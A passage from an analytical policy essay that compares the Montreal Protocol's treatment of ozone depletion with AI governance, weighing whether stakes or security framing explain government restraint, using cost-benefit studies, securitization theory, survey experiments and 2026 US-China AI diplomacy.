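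Other estimates of the cost varied widely. EPA's draft Senate testimony, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* file, gave preliminary cost estimates up to the year 2000 of around $200 million for freezing the two main CFCs and around $700 million for a 30 percent cut. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a later study from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, estimated that the complete phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade in refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the benefit Moore had calculated for much weaker controls.

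The benefits depended on ethical judgments as well as science. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, writes that officials recognized this at the time, because they had to decide how to value risks to life and the welfare of future generations. The choice of discount rate, for example, can greatly change the result. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2 percent a year, but about $7,600 at 5 percent.

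### Acting alone and acting together

Moore's figures were for an international agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) uses EPA estimates, which the economist Scott Barrett had reproduced, to show what the United States could have gained by acting alone. The estimates are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Montreal Protocol | United States applies the same limits alone |
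|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

A country that reduces global pollution by itself usually pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. With ozone, Americans would have gained about $65 for every dollar they spent, even if no other country had acted. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate although all would be better off if they all cooperated.

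By acting alone, however, the United States could mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 percent by 2050 without controls, 10.4 percent with American action alone and 1.9 percent with the treaty. By 2100 the expected losses were 50 percent, 49 percent and 1.2 percent. American action alone would make little difference by then because other countries would be using far more of the chemicals.

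This explains why the Council of Economic Advisers produced such favourable numbers and still opposed unilateral controls. In its talking points for the June meeting with Reagan, the Council warned that the United States could not protect the ozone layer by itself, and that other producers would "get a free ride" while American industry became less competitive. Acting alone was much better than doing nothing, but worth about $2.2 trillion less than the treaty.

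Barrett disagrees with Sunstein about what kind of problem ozone depletion was. His *International Cooperation and the International Commons* lists the ozone layer among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement depends partly on which country one has in mind. Developing countries used few CFCs and wanted to use more, and Sunstein adds that those with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer. Developing countries therefore had little reason to make cuts unless someone paid them.

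The treaty dealt with this through payments and trade restrictions. Threats to restrict trade are often empty because they also hurt the country that carries them out. Barrett argues that the treaty's threat was credible because members worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty, so they had their own reason to stop trading with those countries. The small number of producers also helped. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 manufacturers, and reports that contributions to the fund for developing countries had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

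Some economists go further and argue that such treaties only record what governments would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* tested this claim by estimating how CFC production rose with national income from 1976 to 1988 and projecting the pattern forward. On that projection, production would have tripled over fifty years without the Montreal Protocol. This may be too pessimistic, since the discovery of the ozone hole could have changed governments' behaviour even without a treaty. But it suggests that a treaty was needed even though countries had strong interests in cutting production.

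### Separating the stakes from the framing

Ozone depletion was cheap to fix and framed as an environmental issue, while AI is strategically valuable and framed as a security issue. We cannot tell from these two cases alone whether the stakes or the framing made the difference. Four American decisions, three of them from earlier in this history, allow a better comparison.

| Decision | Framing | Cost of restraint, as officials saw it | Result |
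|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Environmental | Low | Accepted limits |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, 1997 | Environmental | High | Refused limits |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Security | Low | Accepted limits |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Security | High | Refused limits |

In all four, the result matches the cost, not the framing. Sunstein's main comparison is with Kyoto. The best-known analyses suggested that the United States would lose far more from the agreement than it gained. President Bill Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and his successor, George W. Bush, openly opposed it. European governments took the opposite positions. Britain, whose chemical industry exported CFCs, resisted controls on them but later became a leading supporter of action on climate change.

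Four cases are too few to prove the point. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 fits it less well, because Nixon gave up most of a defence his administration had decided to build. A supporter of the stakes view could reply that limiting Soviet defences was worth the sacrifice. That may be true, but if every act of restraint counts as proof that restraint was in the country's interest, no evidence could count against the view. Its supporters need to estimate the stakes before they know the outcome.

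The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence for this view, because the capability came before the security language. The White House gave the NSA its role in evaluating models after Anthropic and OpenAI had built systems with strong hacking abilities, and months later Trump was still dismissing the idea of an AI threat to humanity. But the stakes do more to explain why the government acted than why it gave the deciding role to the NSA and not the Commerce Department.

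It is also unclear which stakes officials should count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* holds that unsafe AI and losing the lead to China would each be catastrophic. If an unsafe model would mainly harm the country that built it, holding it back would protect that country's people even if no other country did the same, much as cutting CFCs would have protected Americans. An official who thinks only about keeping the lead over China would miss this benefit.

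### How framing can change the stakes

Sunstein himself stresses that perceived costs and benefits are what matter, and framing can affect those perceptions. In the 1970s, Americans heard in news reports that spray cans were destroying the earth's protective shield and would cause skin cancer. Consumers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half, and after the 1978 ban, production of aerosols with CFCs fell by nearly 95 percent. Because public alarm had already led to these cuts, American companies had less to lose from a treaty in 1987 than European companies, whose customers had mostly been indifferent to the same science.

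Other critics doubt that governments follow national totals of costs and benefits. Daniel Magraw makes this objection to cost-benefit analysis in a reply to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, another critic's commentary, draws on public-choice theory, which studies how the interests of voters, officials and pressure groups shape policy. A small industry facing large losses may lobby harder than millions of people who would each gain a little.

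The 1987 dispute provides evidence both for and against this view. According to the National Security Archive, Moore's analysis helped win over officials who had stayed out of the dispute. But it did not persuade the Interior Department or the White House science office. Most of the benefits he calculated came from the freeze and the first cut, so his numbers are a weaker explanation for Reagan's decision to make the further 30 percent cut automatic.

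The people who describe the stakes of AI may also profit from the description. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that defining relations between the United States and China mainly as a race will deepen mistrust. If so, the framing would make restraint harder, because each government would have more reason to fear what the other might do.

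### Survey experiments on framing

Experiments can hold the facts constant and change only the description. The best-known early test on AI comes from a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all respondents first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles:

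- a call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official
- a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by a reported 27 percent. No article significantly changed support for cooperation. The appeal to common humanity, which is close to macrosecuritization, did not change either answer.

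This modestly supports the stakes view, with two reservations. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of introducing that idea. The experiment also used three articles and two questions, which gave six chances to find an effect. If the tests were independent and used the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 percent.

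The survey also suggests that people do not see rivalry and cooperation as opposites. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of only -0.05 between the two answers in a sample of 2,000. The correlation was -0.12 among those who read the Musk article, so its warning may have made some of them see a trade-off.

Larger effects have come from experiments that changed the stakes along with the wording. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61 percent for weapons described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 percent for weapons described as offensive and no more effective. People may have been responding to the weapons' usefulness rather than to the wording.

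An experiment by Cheng (2026) challenges the stakes view more strongly. Messages about a technological threat to the nation significantly lowered respondents' positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. In a companion study, Cheng described the same model as domestic, as a rival power's or as the work of an international open-source community. He concludes that people judge AI by the geopolitical identity it represents as well as by what it can do. However, feelings about a product are only indirect evidence of views on whether to limit it.

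In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Framing can therefore affect support for limits, but the study did not test security framing.

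Threatening messages do not always make people more hostile to cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a forum post, describes a test in which some participants read about an AI threat and decided whether to order a military strike. Those participants put the chance of an American-Chinese agreement not to use AI for new biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, while those who had not read the scenario put it at 39 percent. The evidence is weak (the combined p-value for four questions was 0.040), and the participants were estimating what would happen, not saying what they wanted.

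Security framing has also had mixed results for climate change. In a 2012 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave 1,127 Americans an article that presented climate change as a risk to the environment, to public health or to national security. The health article was the most likely to produce emotions that favoured action. The security article may have angered people who already doubted climate change. This counts against the hope that security language wins over sceptics, but the study measured emotions, not what governments did.

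### From public opinion to agency behaviour

Even a large effect on public opinion might not change policy. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 85 percent of Americans agreed that there was global competition over AI, but only 9 percent wanted the government to put speed ahead of rules for safety and data security. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found that they preferred rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. Yet the June 2026 order barred the use of its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

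Analysts disagree about how far apart the public and the government are, partly because they ask different questions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes the two as aligned. Semafor reported a disconnect in March 2026, after a poll for a coalition of artists' groups found that guardrails were more popular than staying ahead of China. People can want both, as they did in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, so a poll can show which they value more only if it makes them choose.

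A country's position in AI may matter too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. This fits the stakes view if people in the two leading countries think they have more to lose from shared rules, though the countries differ in many other ways.

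Researchers sometimes use the public as a stand-in for officials. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a nine-country experiment on AI in national security, defends this practice when there is no theoretical reason to expect the two groups to differ. There is such a reason here, because officials have mandates to carry out and budgets to defend, and their agencies can gain or lose authority depending on how the government classifies an issue.

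A direct test would use serving officials from both civilian and security agencies. Researchers could give them the same technical assessment of a model and randomly vary whether the introduction described a race with a rival, a danger to everyone or an ordinary product hazard. The officials would say whether they would delay the model's release and for how long. Their answers would be hypothetical, so researchers would also need records of real decisions in which the framing or the lead agency changed but the technology did not.

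Speeches are weaker evidence than such records. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America will beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting European-style regulation, and holds that such talk has also reduced international initiatives to statements of principle. But a politician who already opposed regulation would have reason to make the same argument. To show that the argument changed a decision, researchers would need drafts or memos in which officials supported a limit and then dropped it because of competition with China.

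The renaming of the American AI Safety Institute in 2025 comes close to the kind of change researchers need to test this view. The institute kept testing American models, which suggests that the new language made little difference, but it could not block a model, so it had little restraint to lose. The NSA's new role in 2026 is harder to interpret because the models' hacking abilities had grown just before the government changed who was in charge.

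## Why ozone depletion was not treated as a national-security issue

Throughout the 1980s, writers and officials, some of them well known in Washington, tried to bring the environment into security policy. They had little effect on how governments handled ozone. Civilian officials had been drafting a treaty since early in the decade, and the best-known article to call ozone depletion a security matter appeared about eighteen months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987.

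### Calls to widen security, before and after the treaty

The American environmentalist Lester Brown called for a new definition of national security in 1977. In 1980 the Brandt Commission, an independent group on international development, ranked irreversible damage to the biosphere among the greatest threats to human survival, in a passage that E-International Relations quotes. In 1983 the political scientist Richard Ullman proposed a definition that allowed for non-military dangers. He defined a threat to national security as something that could drastically lower people's quality of life "over a relatively brief span of time" or seriously narrow the choices open to a government or to private groups. A 1995 Wilson Center report on environmental security reproduces his definition.

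Ozone depletion fits even this definition badly because the harm, though it could be drastic, would be slow. The ozone layer would thin gradually, and many of the resulting cancers would appear decades after the exposure that caused them.

Two more appeals came before the signing. In late 1985 George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote that the world faced two supreme dangers, nuclear war and the damage that industry and overpopulation were doing to natural resources. Hough (2026), in *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms*, counts this article among the origins of later research on wars over resources. In April 1987 a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian prime minister, declared that the traditional idea of security "must be expanded" to include environmental stress. American diplomats had received their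 authority to negotiate on ozone five months earlier.

In his master's dissertation, *The (Im)possibilty of ‘Environmental Security’*, Trenell (2006) credits the Brundtland report with popularizing the phrase "environmental security". He thinks earlier calls to treat the environment as a security issue failed because soldiers, politicians and the public were preoccupied with the danger of nuclear war.

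Other appeals came too late to influence the protocol. On October 1, 1987, two weeks after the signing, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed environmental cooperation in the Arctic as part of a plan to reduce military tension there. In June 1988, scientists and officials at a Toronto conference on the changing atmosphere and global security warned that the effects of atmospheric pollution could be second only to those of a nuclear war. They asked governments to strengthen the Montreal Protocol to nearly eliminate CFCs by 2000. That September, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, spoke to the UN General Assembly about "ecological security" and suggested turning UNEP into a council that could make effective decisions.

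Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former member of the National Security Council staff, published "Redefining Security" in *Foreign Affairs* in spring 1989. According to Hough's *Ecological Security*, she wanted states to treat ozone depletion, climate change and deforestation as security issues because they were underlying causes of regional instability. This argument is weak for ozone depletion. Thomas Homer-Dixon, who led the best-known research on environmental scarcity and violence, doubted that it would contribute much to conflict in the coming decades.

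The American government adopted the language even later. Floyd dates the first mention of environmental security in the US National Security Strategy to 1991. The 1994 edition listed ozone depletion among the environmental risks that could endanger international stability, and cited American support for the Montreal Protocol as part of the country's environmental record.

### Deudney's objections and Levy's test

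The political scientist Daniel Deudney made the main case against linking the environment to national security in a 1990 article, and in a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He argued that national security had traditionally concerned organized violence, which has little in common with pollution. Like Wæver, he pointed out that environmental damage is mostly unintentional. He added that the people who cause it often live in the same country as those it harms. Military organizations, in his view, are too secretive and centralized for environmental protection, which requires changes in how ordinary people build, farm and dispose of waste. He also argued that disease and accidents kill people too, and that a definition of security that included every such harm would be useless for analysis.

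Deudney also distrusted the emotions that security language arouses. People who have mobilized for a crisis want it to end soon, and "crash" programmes are often bad ones. His examples came from the energy crisis of the 1970s, which led to a costly plan for synthetic fuels and complicated price controls. Ozone policy required patience, because governments had to keep tightening controls for years and then wait decades for the ozone layer to recover.

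Deudney considered one way ozone depletion might lead to violence. If a large polluter refused to join an agreement, other countries might try to force it to cooperate. He thought they were unlikely to use armies, because any country with enough industry to be a major source of the problem would be a poor target for military coercion. The Montreal Protocol's members relied on trade restrictions instead.

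Deudney's point about organizations fits ozone less well. Few companies made CFCs, so governments could control the chemicals at the factory without first persuading millions of people to change their habits. A centralized agency was well suited to that job, and a defence ministry could presumably have tracked CFC production too. In the Wilson Center report, Geoffrey and David Dabelko add that Deudney's critique works better against *national* security than against broader ideas of security that start from cooperation between states.

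Marc Levy, another political scientist, took a narrower approach in 1995, asking which environmental problems threaten a country's vital interests. According to *A Greening of National Security?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, acid rain failed this test because trees and sport fishing, though valuable, are far from vital. Ozone depletion and catastrophic global warming came closest to passing. In *Environment and Security*, an exchange of letters with Levy in the winter of 1995–96, Homer-Dixon agreed that both were direct threats to American security. But he added that they were unlikely to be near-term threats, and that shortages of land, water and fish were already harming hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries.

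Levy still doubted that the security label was useful. He thought it would not change the analysis of the ozone problem or the remedy, and the alarm it caused might draw the attention of Congress and the public to the cost of acting. He suggested that the American response had been so effective partly because people saw ozone depletion as a straightforward "public health and chemical hazard problem".

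Levy's warning is plausible, but the dispute in Reagan's Cabinet does not support its claim about costs, because close scrutiny of the costs had strengthened the case for the treaty. The warning applies better to climate policy, where the costs are much higher.

### Ozone damage as a weapon

Deudney's one exception to his claim that nobody sets out to harm the environment was environmental modification for military purposes. In 1968, for example, the American geophysicist Gordon MacDonald speculated about weapons that could open a temporary hole in the ozone layer above an enemy's territory.

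In July 1974, just after Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss how to prevent environmental warfare. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a UN disarmament office (UNODA) history, records that the two countries submitted identical draft treaties to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in August 1975. *A Sleeping Giant*, a legal study of the treaty, recounts that supporters had presented the subject to the General Assembly as important and urgent. The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978.

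A fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), explains what the treaty covers. It bans the military or other hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if they injure another member state and have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The negotiators defined these terms in a set of "understandings" outside the treaty text:

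- "widespread" means covering several hundred square kilometres
- "long-lasting" means continuing for months, or about a season
- "severe" means seriously disrupting or harming human life, resources or other assets

The understandings also list effects that such techniques might cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in the weather and "changes in the state of the ozone layer".

CFCs easily met the treaty's conditions on effects, since the Antarctic ozone hole covered millions of square kilometres and lasted for about a season each year. But the treaty did not apply, because the companies that made CFCs and the people who used them did not intend to injure another country. Ozone depletion from refrigerators and spray cans was therefore an environmental matter. It would have been a disarmament matter if someone had caused it as an attack, and a state that suspected this could have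 complained to the UN Security Council.

The convention shows that security officials could think of the ozone layer as a military concern, but it is weak evidence that they were worried about it. According to the conference's 1976 report to the United Nations, Romania said that environmental warfare was less urgent than other arms problems and that the drafts reflected the views of states with uniquely advanced technology. Mexico complained that the conference was neglecting nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and feared that the thresholds would make smaller environmental attacks legal. The United States replied that the thresholds would prevent quarrels over trivial incidents and claims that nobody could prove.

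The two superpowers gave up little by renouncing techniques that hardly anyone possessed. The treaty's members have since held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes.

### Weighing the explanations

Ozone depletion stayed outside security policy partly because no one was causing it on purpose, so there was no enemy. The United States, Western Europe and Japan made most of the world's CFCs. An American official who wanted to blame a foreign threat would have had to accuse the country's closest allies, and American consumers too.

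Governments can call something a security issue without naming an enemy. The Clinton administration did so with ozone depletion in 1994. In 2007 Britain persuaded the UN Security Council to hold its first debate on climate change, although Hough reports that China and South Africa led resistance to the idea. The lack of an enemy made governments less likely to treat ozone depletion as a national-security issue, but it did not rule this out.

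Civilian agencies were already working on the problem. On July 30, 1983, the same summer as Ullman's article, UN officials completed UNEP's *Second Revised Draft Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. An earlier UNEP working-group paper describes the plan for a general convention with protocols and annexes that governments could adapt as the science developed, and mentions the social and economic effects of possible controls. In Washington, EPA had legal duties on ozone and a court deadline. A security agency would have had to take the issue away from people who had worked on it for years.

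Civilian agencies already ran ozone policy, but the Commerce Department's loss of ground to the NSA on AI suggests that this would not have been enough to keep them in charge if a powerful agency had wanted to take over. The Defense Department did not ask to lead on ozone. Its recorded interest was in keeping supplies of a solvent and of halons, which it could pursue as one of many agencies in the Cabinet review. Established civilian control and little military interest together best explain who ran ozone policy.

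Ozone policy also did not need emergency powers, because ordinary regulation worked. Like ozone depletion, climate change lacked an enemy and was first taken up by scientists and environment officials, and the same writers called both problems security threats. Governments took climate change to the Security Council after years of talks had failed to stop emissions from rising. They had much less reason to do this with ozone, because the controls were cheap and CFC production was falling.

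Officials could not have known in 1987 that ordinary measures would be enough, so the success of regulation better explains why ozone depletion remained an environmental issue than why it was first treated as one.

Timing explains the language officials used, but not which agencies were in charge. The end of the Cold War gave American security officials a reason to look for new tasks, and in 1993 the Pentagon created a senior post for environmental security. Much of the office's work was cleaning up military sites and preventing pollution. The National Security Council gained a directorate for global environmental affairs under Eileen Claussen, who had previously managed ozone policy at EPA. In the Wilson Center report, she argues that ozone depletion should be a security priority because it could damage American agriculture and other industries.

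A later statement from the US Department of Defense gives three reasons why climate and ozone protection mattered to the armed forces: they had possible implications for national security, the military had to protect the environment in order to keep training, and saving energy made business sense. But when officials began calling ozone depletion a security risk, it had little effect on who managed the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. EPA, the State Department and UNEP continued to do so.

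### Whether ozone was securitized after all

Sears counted the ozone hole as an at least partly successful macrosecuritization, with humanity as the thing to be protected. If he was right, ozone depletion was treated as a security issue, though not a national one.

The Copenhagen School's first requirement is that someone with authority claim a threat to survival. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes policymakers as "facing an existential risk" from the chemicals, but that judgment was made decades later and does not show how officials spoke at the time. Rowland is said to have told his wife in 1973 that the work was going well but looked like the end of the world, but a private remark is not a securitizing move. The American officials who argued for the treaty in 1987 were more restrained, writing about skin cancer, deaths and a margin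 of safety. The protocol's preamble refers to "precautionary measures" and to technical and economic considerations, which is the language of risk and ordinary trade-offs. Campaigners and journalists sometimes went further and wrote about the loss of the earth's protective shield. The requirement is therefore partly met for a threat to humanity, but not for a threat to the state.

The relevant audience must then accept the claim. Governments did accept that ozone loss was dangerous, and the US Senate voted by a huge majority to call for a prompt cut. But senators could support the resolution because they were worried about cancer or crops, without believing that humanity's survival was at stake. So although the vote is good evidence that they supported controls, it is poor evidence of securitization.

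There is even less evidence of extraordinary measures. The Senate approved the treaty through its normal procedure in March 1988, and EPA wrote the domestic rules. The White House kept its negotiating instructions secret, but mainly to protect its bargaining position. The most unusual feature was a voting rule that let two-thirds of the parties, if they accounted for at least half of the members' consumption, tighten the cuts on listed chemicals for everyone, including countries that had voted no. Sears associated such limits on sovereignty with humanity securitization, but governments had accepted this one in advance by ratifying the treaty.

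By these criteria, ozone depletion was politicized, with some risk-based reasoning, but not securitized. Sears used a different test, judging success largely by whether states did enough to reduce the danger, and on ozone they eventually did. This test measures the result well but is little help in explaining how governments reached it, since they could have achieved the same reduction simply because the controls were cheap.

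In Floyd's version, securitization occurs when someone declares a threat to survival and the relevant authorities then change their behaviour and justify the change by that threat. She does not require an audience to accept the claim or officials to break normal rules. American policy in 1987 meets only part of this test, because officials changed their behaviour but justified the change mainly on health and economic grounds. The Clinton years were nearly the reverse, with warnings but little action to match them.

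Trombetta (2008) offers a better defence of Sears in *Environmental security and climate change*. She argues that securitizing the environment also changes what security means in practice, so that prevention and management can replace emergency action. On this view, the lack of emergency measures does not show that a security appeal failed. The Montreal Protocol, with its early action and regular reviews of the science, looks much like the kind of policy she describes.

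Trombetta's argument still requires that someone made a security appeal, and there is little evidence from 1987 that anyone did. Her approach also makes it harder to say what falls outside security. If prevention and management are enough to make something a security policy, an aircraft inspection or a limit on lead in paint could qualify, and we would no longer learn much from hearing a policy described that way. Deudney had warned about this loss of meaning in 1990.

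How ozone is classified matters most for Sears's remedy, which was to persuade governments to treat dangers as threats to humanity. If ozone is excluded, all his remaining successes involve weapons or their effects, and all his remaining environmental cases are failures. Ozone is also his only success in which the danger came from products that companies sold to ordinary customers, so without it, people who want to limit commercial AI by appealing to the survival of humanity would lose their closest precedent.

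If ozone depletion was not securitized, it is a better precedent for Wæver's preference for handling problems through ordinary politics, since that is how governments accepted binding limits. The ozone case cannot show that security framing would have prevented those limits, because nobody in charge of the negotiations tried it.

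## Whether the threat is the technology or a rival

A tonne of CFCs did the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country released it, so no government could have protected its people from Soviet CFCs by making more of its own. Officials do argue that a country can protect itself from a rival's AI by building better AI. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American AI labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Many people who build AI models, however, think advanced AI would be dangerous whoever built it.

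All three views of security framing depend on whether the threat is the technology or a rival. If the technology is the threat, a country that limits its own models makes its people safer, and security officials have a reason to recommend limits, as Nixon's advisers did with germ weapons. But the same limits seem to help the rival if the rival is the threat, and critics of security framing expect this to happen. Supporters of the stakes view would treat both descriptions as estimates that could be wrong.

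### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a rival is going to build a powerful AI system, and a state must decide whether to build one too. Let H be the harm the state would suffer in a catastrophe, p the amount its own project adds to the probability of one, and D the disadvantage of having no such system when the rival has one. By holding back, the state avoids an expected harm of pH but accepts the disadvantage D, so restraint is the better choice when pH is greater than D.

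If H is 1,000 and D is 50, the break-even value of p is 5 percent. At 2 percent, restraint avoids an expected harm of 20 but brings a loss of 50, so the state should build. At 10 percent, restraint avoids an expected harm of 100 and still brings a loss of 50, so the state should hold back even though its rival does not.

Framing can change what officials believe about either quantity.

| What officials believe | p | Harm avoided (pH) | Disadvantage (D) | Net result of restraint |
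|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is fairly safe | 2% | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| The technology is dangerous | 10% | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| The technology is dangerous, and falling behind would be disastrous | 10% | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| The technology is fairly safe, and a lead would not last | 2% | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Warnings about the technology mainly raise p, and warnings about a rival mainly raise D. When D is 200, the break-even point is 20 percent, so an official who saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would still choose to build. Security framing can therefore defeat restraint without anyone denying that AI is dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and fears that governments worried about falling behind would tolerate catastrophic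 risks.

A country that gave up CFCs while others kept them would have to pay for substitutes and might perhaps lose some business, but nobody thought it would be at the mercy of the countries that still had them.

The illustration treats the rival's decision as fixed, although a rival might hold back in response to restraint or hurry in response to alarm. It also treats p and D as independent, but a government that fears falling behind may skip tests and so make an accident more likely. It omits harm to other countries, the everyday benefits of AI, and intermediate options, such as a three-month delay.

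Nobody can estimate these quantities for AI the way the EPA estimated skin cancers. If H means human extinction, some people would say no disadvantage could justify even a small p. Others think a hostile government with superintelligence could rule permanently, which would make D almost as large as H.

### How essays, scientists and governments describe the threat

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* emphasizes the threat from a rival more than the threat from the technology. The phrase "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI itself might pose to human survival. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just as AI progress is about to accelerate.

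Word counts measure emphasis and can miss an argument made in other words. But the order of Aschenbrenner's three principles matches the counts. He put "We must not screw it up" last, after national security and American leadership.

Scientists who speak as a group usually name the technology as the threat, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found in their American sample. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers wrote a joint statement on preventing "unacceptable risks to humanity". In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train or deploy a system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, adds that developers who cannot do so should not be allowed to build it. Their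 standard would apply equally to Chinese and American developers.

American officials have described both threats, sometimes in the same speech. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes both passages as examples of the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal the most advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). However, the order Trump signed a few weeks later, in June 2026, treats a capability as dangerous even when an American company built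 it, by having the NSA test the hacking abilities of American models.

Chinese leaders tend to pair the danger of AI with the need for growth. At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi Jinping said the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's case for unfettered development to keep the American edge, and describes the meeting as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. In its official account of the talks, China proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (summarized in Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Two months later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs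 at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

These statements are weak evidence of what China would give up. A country that is behind has an interest in limits that would slow the leader, and China was also complaining about American controls on chips. Xi's words would be stronger evidence if China had delayed one of its own models on safety grounds.

### Whether the race is as described

A large D is plausible only if the rival wants the same prize and whoever gets it first can keep it long enough to gain a lasting benefit. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

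The Carnegie Endowment wrote in August 2024 that China's leaders were acutely concerned about falling further behind the United States and were pushing hard to catch up. In July, the Communist Party had called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In a 2025 study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment traced Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whose concerns gradually reached people with more influence over policy. On this evidence, Chinese leaders both want to catch up and worry about the technology, much like their American counterparts.

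Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China trying to be first to superintelligence, not just wanting to catch up. Xi's speech in Shenzhen was about using AI to upgrade industries, which suggests a contest over wealth and adoption. But he was speaking at an economic forum, where a government would not announce a secret crash programme.

The charge of theft also fits poorly with the view that China is competing independently. A company that relies on copying American models cannot easily get far ahead of them, so an American slowdown would probably slow that company too. The effect would not last long if Chinese companies could switch to their own research.

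*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. It also disputes that rules slow companies down much, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and pointing to carmakers that prospered under environmental standards.

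The shrinking gap supports two opposite conclusions. If a lead soon disappears and brings little while it lasts, D is small and little is lost through restraint. But a smaller gap also means that a shorter pause would be enough for the leader to lose first place. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks AI systems will soon design their own successors, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI progress will continue to spread as it has so far, and past benchmark scores can't show whether it will.

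Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence. If he is right, a short delay would be less risky for the United States than the benchmark scores suggest. He nevertheless stressed the need to stay ahead.

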